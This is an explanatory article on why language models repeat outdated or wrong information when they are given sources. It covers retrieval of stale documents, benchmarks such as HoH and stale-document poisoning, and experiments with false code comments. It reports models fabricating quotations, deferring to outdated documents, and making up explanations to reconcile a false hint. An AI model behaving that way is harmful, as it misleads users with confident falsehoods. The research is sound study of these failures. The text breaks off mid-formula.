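# Why AI models state outdated or wrong information as fact when they have been given a source

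## What happens when a language model answers from a source?

A language model is a program that writes answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do many tools for reading and changing code. People often give these systems a source to work from, such as a manual, a contract, a folder of code, or a page of search results. This usually improves the answers, but they still contain mistakes, including some about things the source states plainly. A model may repeat a statement that stopped being true two years ago, contradict a correct document, or quote a sentence that appears nowhere. It often states these errors as firmly as it states correct answers.

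Researchers call most of these mistakes "hallucinations", a word they use in several senses. The mistakes have different causes, and those differences begin with how a model turns a source into an answer.

### One token at a time

In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other words smaller probabilities. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, say "all", adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of "the" is now 0.77. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds.

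A model's context is everything it has to work with in a given round: the operator's instructions, the user's question, any documents, and the part of the answer written so far. A conversation is also a document, as course notes from Calvin University explain. Software joins the turns into one long text, with markers to show who is speaking, and the model continues it. The context has a maximum size, which for the flagship models of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to its lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

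The model also uses what it retains from training. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its computations, so that it gets better at predicting each next word. It learns facts as a by-product. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The most probable next word is "Charles", followed by "Darwin", even with no document about Darwin in the context. This stored knowledge is called parametric memory because it is in the parameters. The training text ends at a cutoff date, and the parameters stay the same until developers train the model again, so until then the model can get information about later changes only through the context.

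Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write the whole process as one formula. Multiplied out, it comes to this:

$$P_\theta(Y \mid C, X) = P_\theta(y_1 \mid C, X) \times P_\theta(y_2 \mid C, X, y_1) \times P_\theta(y_3 \mid C, X, y_1, y_2) \times \cdots$$

Here *X* is the question, *C* is the supplied material, *Y* is the answer, and the numbered *y*'s are the answer's tokens in order. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. θ stands for the parameters, and so for parametric memory. Source and memory therefore both affect every token, but the model produces only one probability for each candidate token, with no separate measure of how much came from *C* and how much from θ.

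*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model is given a document containing the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris", and it gives the same answer to the same question when the document is about the capital of Canada instead. In the second case the answer can only have come from memory, but in the first it could have come from the document, from memory or from both. When both routes lead to the same text, nobody can tell from the text which route the model took. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for this problem.

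This limit applies to the model's output. Afendulev and colleagues found a trace related to the source in the model's internal state after it had answered, but they leave open whether the trace records that a document was available or that the model used it. Readers can't see this trace, and a phrase like "according to the manual" doesn't let them tell whether the model used the manual, because the model generates that phrase by the same prediction as the rest of the sentence.

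### How a source gets into the context

The simplest way to give a model a source is for the user to paste it in. Two other ways matter more here because, in both, software chooses what the model reads.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection for relevant passages and putting them into the model's context before it answers. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020), which joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used one of the simplest possible versions, searching Wikipedia for text relevant to the question and attaching that text to the question.

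Newer systems add more steps, and the one Trinh and colleagues used is a reasonable example. The software cuts every document into passages of 500 tokens, each overlapping the next by 50. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a query arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too and fetches the ten passages whose embeddings are closest. A language model then scores each of the ten for relevance on a ten-point scale, and the software keeps the best three. Trinh and colleagues included the right answer in their query because they were building a test set. A working system searches with only the question, then puts the selected passages into the context beside it, and the model starts to write.

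This pipeline ranks passages by relevance, and a page from last year's manual is just as relevant to a question as the page that replaced it. The two may differ by a single word. Splitting documents into passages can make outdated text harder to identify, since the version number on the title page may end up in a different passage from the paragraph it applies to. The index is also a copy, so it becomes outdated when someone edits the originals and nobody rebuilds it.

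Coding agents use the second route. A coding agent is a language model running in a loop with tools that read files, edit code and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's agent, handles a user's request for an architecture diagram in `README.md`, the file that introduces a project. Codex assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. In this example, it requests `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The model cannot run commands itself, so the surrounding program runs the command, adds the printed text to the end of the prompt and calls the model again with the longer prompt. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

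When an agent "opens a file", a program copies the file's text into the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it handles a bug by searching for the relevant files, reading several, editing them and running the tests, using each result to decide the next step. By then the context holds the conversation, file contents, command output and an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, that the agent loads at the start of a session. Developers train models to give more weight to system and user messages than to text that tools return.

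An agent that opens a file on demand gets its current version, while a prepared index may be out of date. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* makes this point and also lists file names, folders and timestamps as signals an agent can use. But the agent gets those signals only if a tool returns them, and `cat` prints a file's text without its timestamp. If someone edits the file after the agent reads it, the old text stays in the context, which is why Claude Code inserts a note when a file it has read changes on disk. When a long session fills the context, the software replaces the conversation with a summary, and later answers may rely on that summary instead of the file.

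A current file can still contain an outdated sentence, of course. No amount of fresh reading helps with that.

### Faithful, accurate, primary

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied source, whether or not the source is true, and factually accurate if it agrees with the world as it is now. People confuse faithfulness with factual accuracy because the two are nearly the same when the source is good.

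*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unfaithful answers from factually wrong ones by comparing each claim in an answer with a reference text. An answer is unfaithful if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. It is factually wrong if any claim contradicts the reference, or if any specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false. For example, if the reference is just "Charles Darwin" and the answer is "Charles Darwin, in 1859", the answer is accurate but unfaithful, because the date is true but isn't in the reference.

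The reverse case, in which an answer follows a wrong source exactly, matters more for this subject. Valjakka and colleagues can count a contradiction of the reference as a factual error because they work with quiz questions, where the reference answer is presumed right. Under their test, a correct answer that contradicts an outdated manual would fail on both factuality and faithfulness, while an answer that repeats the manual would pass on faithfulness. Checking answers against documents will therefore never catch an error in the documents. *HalluLens* (2025) makes the related argument that consistency with the source should be kept separate from factuality because the two need different remedies.

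The term "primary source" causes confusion because it refers to a document's origin, not its date. A primary source is the original document on a matter, such as the code, the official documentation or the research paper, rather than someone else's account of it. Trinh and colleagues mention `df.append()`, a method in the popular data-handling library pandas that works in version 1.x but that version 2.0 removed. The official 1.x documentation is a primary source, but it will mislead anyone who has installed 2.0. It has become a stale source, meaning that it was correct when written but is now false for the current version because pandas has changed. A blog post from last week might be correct on this point even though it is a secondary source.

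### Three errors in one function

Here is an invented example of a Python function. The text between the triple quotation marks is a docstring, a comment that describes what the function does.

```python
def find_user(user_id):
    """Return the user with this id, or None if there is no such user."""
    user = database.get(user_id)
    if user is None:
        raise UserNotFound(user_id)
    return user
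```

The function originally returned `None`, Python's value for "nothing", when the database had no such user. A programmer later changed it to raise an error instead, which stops the program unless other code handles it, but didn't update the docstring. Python ignores the docstring when it runs the function, so only the code determines what happens.

Someone now gives this file to a model and asks what `find_user` does when the user is missing. The context contains everything the model needs to answer correctly that the function raises `UserNotFound` and that the docstring, which still mentions `None`, is out of date.

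In the first wrong answer, "It returns `None`," the model accurately repeats an outdated docstring. It has not made the claim up, and it need not have relied on outdated training data. The docstring is also part of a primary source, in the same file as the code that contradicts it. The error is in the file, so correcting the docstring removes the cause.

Now suppose the programmer had corrected the docstring, so that comment and code both describe the error, but the model still answers, "It returns `None`." The mistake is the same, but here parametric memory has overridden a correct source. The training text may have included an earlier release of the project, or thousands of other lookup functions that do return `None`. A disagreement between the supplied text and what the model learned in training is called a context-memory conflict. Editing the docstring would not help here, because it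 is already correct. Since the answer is the same in both cases, the only way to tell which mistake occurred is to check what the context contained. With the original file, the two causes can also work together, with the old comment and the old memory both favouring `None` against two lines of code.

The third wrong answer reads: "It raises `UserNotFound`. As the docstring notes, 'callers should retry once before treating the account as deleted.'" The first sentence is true, but the quotation is fabricated. Its words don't appear in the docstring, the code, or any earlier version of either. *HAD* (2025), a classification of hallucinations, calls such material "baseless information" and lists it separately from contradictions of the input. Under the test of Valjakka and colleagues, one false specific detail makes the whole answer wrong, even if the rest is correct. The model generates an opening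 quotation mark like any other token, and nothing in the way it generates text forces it to copy the words that follow from a source.

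## What does an outdated document do to an answer?

In the `find_user` example, the outdated docstring sat directly above the code that contradicted it, so anyone who read the whole function could catch the mistake. A model that answers from a document collection often has less evidence that a document is outdated. The search may return last year's policy without this year's, or it may return both with nothing to show which one is in force.

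### Why a search returns the old version

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy document amended from "30 days" to "60 days". If the policy is about refunds and a customer asks how long they have to return a purchase, the question matches both versions equally well, because both are about returning purchases and the question contains neither number.

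An embedding search usually scores a match by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding *q* and the passage's embedding *d*:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

If every embedding has length 1, the scores of the old and new passages can't differ by more than the distance between their embeddings:

$$|\text{sim}(q, d_{\text{old}}) - \text{sim}(q, d_{\text{new}})| \le \lVert d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

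Changing one number in a paragraph barely changes its embedding, so the old and new versions get almost the same score for any question. A minor difference in wording can then decide which one ranks first. Keyword search has the same weakness, because the versions share nearly all their words.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, tested a search engine that held both current and earlier versions of Wikipedia articles. When the engine ranked by keywords alone, its top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with the outdated answer for 88%. Adding a rule that lowers a document's score as it ages cut the outdated share to 50%, but it also cut the current share to 70%. Embedding models had trouble separating the versions too. Of the two tested, the one that found more current passages also found more outdated ones.

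### Why the old text gives no warning

People write documents in the present tense about what is true at the time, so a refund policy written in 2024 doesn't say that it will lapse in 2025. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) generates outdated test documents with a prompt that instructs a model to present the contents as correct on the day of writing and to avoid phrases such as "previously" and "back in". In these documents, the date field is the only sign of age, and an extracted passage may not include it.

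A date on the document also helps little unless the model knows today's date, which its parameters can't supply. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions name a current year within one year of the end of their training data. They also inferred each model's current year indirectly, by giving it openings such as "In 2021 there" and comparing the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more probable is the model's implied current year, and it is also close to the end of the training data.

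Putting a different year in the prompt changed the year the models named for 94.6% of the target years, but it changed the year their verb tenses implied for only 1.7%. These were small open models, and choosing a verb tense is a very different task from judging a manual. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that one line with today's date corrects everything in an answer that depends on the date.

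Many chat services give the model the current date in text the user doesn't see. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) show OpenAI's GPT-5.1 giving the correct date even though the user's prompt did not contain it. They also ran nine open models with every date in 2024, changing nothing else. The questions had nothing to do with the date, but scores varied by up to 6 points on multiple-choice tests and 14 points on school mathematics, and no date was reliably better than another. For benchmarks, they recommend removing the date or using the same one throughout. That makes scores easier to compare, but a model given no date or a false one can't work out how old a document is.

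### The HoH benchmark

Ouyang and colleagues built their search engine as part of HoH, a benchmark that measures how outdated text affects answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences that editors had changed. Many edits alter only the wording, so the researchers trained a small model on 2,000 hand-checked sentence pairs to identify factual changes, which it did with 96.8% accuracy. A language model then turned each factual change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one. This produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 for testing.

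Another language model graded the answers. A correct answer scores +1, an admission of not knowing scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1. On ten questions, a system that gets six right, gives the outdated answer three times, and says "I don't know" once scores 6 − 3 = 3, or 30%. A system that gets three right and says "I don't know" seven times also scores 30%. Any wrong answer therefore makes the score lower than the share of correct answers.

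The conditions were favourable because the prompt included the current date, the date each document last changed, and an instruction to prioritise the most recent information. Llama-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, scored 51.7%. The smaller Llama-8B scored 40.0%, and Qwen-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 29.9%.

Those scores reflect both search failures and reading failures. To test reading alone, Ouyang and colleagues also gave the models a fixed set of passages that always included the current answer. In the first column of the table below, the other six passages are irrelevant. In the remaining columns, an outdated passage replaces one of those six, and the columns differ only in the order of the passages.

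| Model | No outdated passage | One outdated passage, best match first | One outdated passage, newest first | One outdated passage, newest last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 88.0% | 63.9% | 75.1% | 51.2% |
| Llama-8B | 80.9% | 49.2% | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| Qwen-7B | 70.2% | 33.4% | −2.8% | 44.0% |

Irrelevant passages did little harm: Llama-70B lost less than two points as their number rose to six. Ouyang and colleagues report that outdated text reduces performance by 20% or more even when the current passage is present. In this test, a single outdated passage lowered the three models' scores by 24 to 37 points when the best match came first. The effect depends on the order of the passages, though. With the newest passage first, Llama-70B lost only 13 points, but Qwen-7B did so badly that it would have scored higher by declining every question, as it answered 38% correctly and 41% incorrectly.

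The models did worse with only an outdated passage than with no useful passage. When they had no useful passage, they often said that they didn't know, which loses no points under the scoring rule. They tended to give the old answer when they had only the outdated passage, and lost one point each time.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which passages were current. Llama-70B answered wrongly only 4% of the time when it classified both the current and the outdated passage correctly, and 73% of the time when it misjudged both. Even when it recognised the outdated passage as outdated, it answered wrongly 36% of the time if it failed to recognise the current one as current.

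These are open models from 2024, small by today's standards, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a leading model in 2026 would fail. The old and new test passages are also mostly versions of the same Wikipedia article, so they are more alike than outdated and current information on the web, which comes from many places.

### When the old document arrives alone

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) examines what happens when a model that already gives the right answer receives one outdated document. The study uses dated official sources to collect 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. The US Supreme Court made a reversal of this kind in 2024, when its *Loper Bright* decision ended four decades of courts deferring to federal agencies under an earlier ruling, *Chevron*. Many legal summaries that had been accurate were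 immediately wrong.

The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only the ones a model answered correctly. They then added an outdated document and counted how many answers stopped being correct. When a plain heading gave the document's year, Llama-8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers and Qwen-7B lost 37%. The losses rose to 66% and 75% with another version of the prompt, which told the models to "follow the dated documentation" if it conflicted with their prior knowledge.

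Larger models were no safer in medicine. Under that instruction, Llama-70B lost 91% of its correct answers in medicine but only 17% in software. Software was the most resistant field for three of the four open models. The models were much better at using a document than at recognizing when to stop using it. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the old medical documents with up-to-date ones, the models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions.

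GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026 and the newest in these tests, answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own, but an outdated document overturned 74 of those answers. Outdated documents also overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software, and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues call this a stress test, and it appears to have included the instruction to follow the document. The medical figure is therefore better evidence of how far a strong model will defer when told to than of how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer.

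Another experiment tested whether dates would help. The researchers took 50 reversals and showed each historical document to a model twice, once with an evaluation date on which its advice still applied and once with a later date on which it did not. The model chose between the old answer and the current one. The measure was

$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{superseded}}$$

where each *R* is the share of questions on which the model chose the old answer. A perfect model would choose it every time while the document was valid and never afterwards, for a *G* of 1. A model that ignored the date would get 0.

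Given only the dates, Qwen-72B scored 0.12 and Llama-70B scored 0.14. Also telling them when the advice had stopped applying raised their scores to 1.00 and 0.94. Smaller models improved much less, and none scored above 0.42.

A careful human would struggle with the dates-only version too. A reader can see from the date how old a guideline is, but not whether it has been replaced, and some old guidelines are still in force. When the larger models were given that missing information, they could apply it almost perfectly. Most document collections don't include it, because publishers of a new version rarely go back to mark the old one.

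### What makes a model choose one passage over another

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024), an early study of how models choose between conflicting passages, used real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question affected the model's answer far more than its style did. Adding a line at the top to state that the text was about that question made the model substantially more likely to agree with the page. Scientific references and a confident tone, which might sway a human reader, had a neutral or negative effect.

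A model that judges sources by relevance can't be relied on to weigh them as a librarian would, because the outdated page was also retrieved for its relevance.

Later experiments show that calling a document current can also sway a model. Ahmed and colleagues compared their plain heading with one that called the same old document the "most current" documentation. When the prompt didn't tell the models to follow the document, the label raised Qwen-7B's losses from 37% to 61%. Llama-8B's rose only from 30% to 34%, a difference small enough to be chance. When the prompt did tell them to follow it, the label made no detectable difference to either model.

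Even invented dates have a similar effect. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven models to rank 100 passages for relevance to a query. They then added made-up publication dates without changing the passages' text, giving the newest date to the passage in last place and an older one to each passage above it, and asked for a new ranking. Every model moved newer-looking passages up, making the top ten between 0.8 and 4.8 years newer on average, and one passage moved 95 places.

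In a second test, Fang and colleagues had models choose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and had the models choose again. Llama3-8B switched its choice in 25% of pairs and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. Some of these switches may have come from adding any text at all, since the passages had no dates in the first round. The test also covered only models from 2023 and 2024.

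Preferring newer dates makes sense if the date records when the information changed, but dates on web pages often record something else. A site owner may reset the "last updated" date after fixing only a typo. Search tools can also attach the date they collected the page, so an old page collected this morning can appear new.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests how collection dates affect a model's answers when it has an older and a newer version of a page. One question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. A Wikipedia revision from August 2024 lists the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from July 2025 lists the Boston Bruins, which is the correct answer. Each revision carries its own timestamp. The researchers labelled one revision as collected on 16 July and the other as collected on 17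 July, then swapped the labels and compared the answers.

Across 595 pages, accuracy in five open models fell by 38 to 51 points when the two revisions' collection dates were swapped so that the older revision had the date matching the question. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 77% to 28%. The swap should have made no difference, since it changed neither the texts nor the revision dates. Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped, with losses of 38 to 51 points on a separate set of 128 pages. Swapping collection dates that were months after the question had little effect, so the models were not simply choosing whichever page had the earlier one.

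The two leading commercial models in the study did far better. On those 128 pages, the swap changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by at most 2.3 points, which could be chance. On questions about invented records, which the models couldn't answer from memory, both were right every time at high effort. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points, but mainly because it gave longer answers or mentioned both versions. Only one of its 256 answers under the harder labelling gave the old fact alone.

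Both commercial models reason before they answer, which may be part of the explanation. Turning on reasoning in the open model Qwen3.5-35B reduced its loss from 30 points to 11. But Nemotron-3-Nano, another open model, lost 52 points with reasoning on, so reasoning alone does not reliably protect a model.

The good results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are compatible with the bad one for GPT-5.5. Oh and colleagues gave their models both versions, each with its revision date, and asked them to pick the right one. GPT-5.5 had only the old document and, apparently, an instruction to trust it. Current models seem able to compare two dated versions, but that doesn't help when a search returns only one.

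A publisher's name is also little help in choosing between versions. An official site may host both the old manual and the new one, so a preference for official sources favours neither. In the tests by Ouyang and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues, both versions also come from the same source, Wikipedia.

The newest version of a document isn't always the right one for the model to use. Someone whose project still runs pandas 1.x, for instance, needs the 1.x documentation. Questions about the past can also require an older version, such as the revision that shows which team Harris played for on 1 September 2024.

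Oh and colleagues asked questions of this kind too, and the open models often failed to choose the older revision when given both, even without collection dates that could mislead them. Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points when a program first selected the latest revision made on or before the date in the question and gave the model only that one. The program must be given the date the question is about. It also discards everything written after that date, including later corrections of mistakes about it, so it can give the model wrong information.

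## Why does a model believe a comment that the code contradicts?

In the `find_user` example, we know that a programmer changed what the function does and forgot to update the docstring. Someone who opens the file without knowing this sees only a docstring about `None` above code that raises `UserNotFound`. The docstring may be stale, or it may describe the agreed design, which the rest of the program relies on, and the programmer may have written the code wrongly. A stale docstring should be rewritten, but rewriting it when the code is wrong would hide a bug.

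*Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) describes this ambiguity in Java programs, where documentation may be out of date and code may be faulty, so neither is authoritative in itself. The wording of the code can suggest which is wrong. A programmer probably wouldn't type `raise UserNotFound(user_id)` by accident, so that line looks like a deliberate change, whereas a `<` where the comment calls for `<=` looks like a slip. Stronger evidence usually lies outside the function, so a model with only the function in its context doesn't have it. The version history shows which line changed last, and the code that calls `find_user` shows whether other programmers check for `None` or prepare for an error.

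Experiments that ask a model for a program's output give the clearest evidence that a comment has misled it, because the code alone determines the right answer. A model that writes a test or fixes a bug has to decide what someone intended the code to do, and there may not be one right answer.

### False comments in working programs

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models in an experiment of this kind. An earlier version, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), breaks down the results by model and by type of change. The models date mostly from 2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen.

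For each question, the model sees a short Python function and an input, and must say what the function returns. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 use small programs that a language model wrote, and 479 use solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The researchers removed the original comments and scored each model on the bare code. They then inserted false comments beside definitions, loops, conditions and return statements. GPT-4o drafted these comments, and the researchers kept only those that were worded generally and contradicted the code. They also ran every altered program to confirm that it still worked.

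When the models had to answer at once, the false comments lowered their scores by an average of 13.5 percentage points. The loss was larger on the LeetCode programs (16 points) than on the artificial ones (12 points), and it varied widely between models. On the LeetCode programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7. In a further test on Qwen models, scores fell as the researchers added comments in more places, and the smaller models' scores fell fastest.

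False text misleads the models even when it isn't marked as a comment. When the researchers put false messages in `print` statements, which display text without changing the value a function returns, the average loss was 13.3 points, almost the same as for comments.

Lam and colleagues also tried comments that gave a plausible but false hint about how the program behaves. These lowered the models' scores by 11 points on average, and by 18 points on the LeetCode programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on those programs fell by 32 points, although the general comments had had little effect on it. Stale comments are probably closer to these hints than to the general comments, because they are specific and were once true, so a model that ignores vague false comments may still believe them.

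### Does working through the code help?

Asking a model to work through the program step by step before it answers makes it harder to mislead. Without this step, models lost on average 24% of their correct answers when given the general false comments and 20% when given the hints. With it, they lost 15% and 6%. Each intermediate result becomes part of the context, so the model can base its answer on those results rather than on the comment.

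Telling a model to ignore the comments helped far less by itself. The table below shows the share of LeetCode questions three models answered correctly with bare code, with general false comments, and with the same comments plus an instruction to ignore them.

| Model and method | No comments | False comments | False comments, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, immediate answer | 67.8% | 39.7% | 41.8% |
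| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 92.1% | 70.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, immediate answer | 64.5% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 94.4% | 87.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, immediate answer | 54.9% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step by step | 90.4% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

The instruction added at most two points when the models answered immediately. When DeepSeek-V3 worked step by step, the instruction added twelve points, but the score was still ten points lower than on code without comments. One explanation is that a model can disregard a comment only if it can reach the answer another way, and it has little room to compute the answer when it responds immediately.

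Reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long working-out before every answer, did better still against general comments. The three that Lam and colleagues tested lost at most 6 points, except that OpenAI's o3-mini lost 12 on the LeetCode programs at its low-effort setting. With false hints, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B lost about 2 points or less, while o3-mini lost 20 points on the LeetCode programs at low effort and 28 at high effort. At high effort it had answered all of those questions correctly from the code alone, so the extra working-out made the hint more harmful.

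QwQ-32B kept its accuracy, but its average reasoning length on the LeetCode programs grew from about 1,500 tokens to 3,700. On four of the 479 questions, its reasoning exceeded 32,000 tokens. In one of these, the model correctly traced the code to the right output, then returned to the false hint and rechecked its trace. After several rounds of this, it began trying possibilities one by one and making up explanations to reconcile the hint with the code. It finally generated the word "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

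The trace had already settled the question, and the hint added no evidence about what the program does. But the hint stayed in the context and kept affecting the probability of every new token. A model can therefore work out correctly what the code does and still fail to give that result as its answer.

False comments don't lower scores on every task. Lam and colleagues also gave the models an output and asked for any input that would produce it. With the general false comments, scores on this task rose slightly on average. Many inputs can be right, so a model that skips part of the program because of a comment can still find one that works. The specific hints did lower scores.

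### When the code changes and the comment stays

Asking a model to predict code's output tests only whether a comment changes its answer. Ulfat and colleagues used a method they call TRACE to test directly whether a model can tell that a comment and the code disagree, which a programmer needs to know in order to fix either one.

The study used 456 Java methods (functions) from 25 real projects. Each method came with its signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output), its Javadoc (Java's form of a docstring), and the opening lines of a test. The researchers made six altered versions of each method. Three removed parts of the Javadoc, one added a fault to the Javadoc, one added a fault to the code, and one created a contradiction by changing the Javadoc, the code or both. The faults had three levels, from an obvious contradiction to a small difference in a rare case. Two people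 with Java experience checked the versions that contained faults.

Seven models judged all these versions and the originals, and returned 22,339 valid responses. The newest models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. The prompt didn't reveal what had changed and instructed the models not to favour documentation or code by default. Each model scored the quality of every part, listed any conflicts, ranked the parts by reliability and stated its confidence.

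A model can catch every conflict by reporting one everywhere, so the detection rates mean little without the false alarms. GPT-4o reported a conflict in 6% of the unaltered methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 39%. Some of those reports may have been right, since real projects contain real mismatches. Ulfat and colleagues subtracted each model's false-alarm rate from its detection rate:

$$\text{net detection} = \text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}$$

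GPT-5.2, for example, reported 87.5% of the faults in the Javadoc and raised false alarms on 11% of the unaltered methods, for a net detection of 76.5 points. Across the seven models, net detection was 55 to 77 points for faults in the Javadoc, but 14 to 43 points for faults in the code. Among the deliberate contradictions, detection was 21 to 43 points lower when only the code had changed than when both the code and the Javadoc had.

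In all these cases the model is given documentation next to code that doesn't match it. A reader who compared the two carefully should notice the mismatch about equally often, whichever one the researchers had edited. Part of the difference may come from the edits themselves. A false sentence in the Javadoc can contradict the method's name, its signature and the start of the test, so a model may catch it without working out what the code does. The model may catch a changed condition inside the code only by working that out.

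Comments usually go stale because someone changes the code without updating the comment, and the models had the most trouble detecting this kind of mismatch. The old comment is still fluent, fits the function's name and describes something the function once did. An instruction file for a coding agent goes stale in the same way when the project changes and nobody updates the file.

When Ulfat and colleagues changed the code for TRACE, they put a fault in it, so their scoring treats the code as wrong and the Javadoc as right. When a comment has simply gone out of date, the code is usually right. This difference doesn't affect the detection results, because the code and comment disagree either way, but it changes what the reliability rankings mean.

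The researchers compared each ranking with the known fault using Kendall's τ, which measures agreement from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.33 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.30 at moving a faulty Javadoc down the ranking, and the other models scored lower. No model scored above 0.10 at moving faulty code down. In TRACE that is a failure, because the models kept relying on code that contained a bug. If the comment were stale instead, the models would be right to keep the code high in the ranking, and the weak results for faulty Javadoc would be the concern.

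Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same reversal. It often detected a contradiction but named only the Javadoc as the affected part. The strict scoring counted that answer as a miss, though it would often be the right one for someone looking for stale comments.

Models missed some contradictions because the difference was small. GPT-4o found 76% of the obvious contradictions but only 32% of the subtle ones, as one would expect if it compares wording more than behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 96% to 86%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale also held up well on subtle cases, falling from 92% to 80%, but it still did much worse when only the code had changed, so being able to spot small differences doesn't remove the weakness.

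For six of the seven models, stated confidence didn't reveal the misses either. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was about the same whether the model had found a contradiction or missed it, so a developer who rechecked only the low-confidence answers would find few of the missed contradictions. The exception was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose average confidence was 0.73 higher when it had found a contradiction.

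### Where the comment takes effect inside the model

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, looked for the point inside a model where a misleading comment or name changes the result. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. The following invented function is similar to theirs.

```python
# Return True if n is even
def compute(n):
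    return n % 2 == 0
```

In this version, the comment and the code agree. A second version changes "even" to "odd" in the comment and leaves the code alone. A third keeps "even" and changes the `0` to `1`, so the code tests for odd numbers. The researchers kept the number of tokens the same across versions, so that every token had a counterpart at the same position in the others.

They gave these functions to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked for the output. The table shows the share of correct answers, meaning those that matched what the code does.

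| Model | Comment or name agrees with code | Comment or name changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The average drop was 39.7 points, about three times the drop Lam and colleagues found with general false comments. The models are smaller, and the selection of examples also inflates the figure. Abdelsalam and colleagues needed cases in which the error occurs, so they kept a pair of versions only if it misled at least one of the four models. The result is therefore a poor guide to how often such errors happen in ordinary code.

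The researchers used activation patching to find where the error arises. These language models process text through 28 or 32 layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, using that token and the tokens before it. The researchers ran a model on two versions of a function and saved these lists. They then ran it again on one version, the destination, but replaced the list for a single token at a single layer with the saved list from the other version, the source. If the model's preference moved towards the answer that goes with the source, that list carried some of the difference between the two versions.

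They measured the movement with a recovery score, which in essence is

$$R = \frac{m_P - m_D}{m_S - m_D}$$

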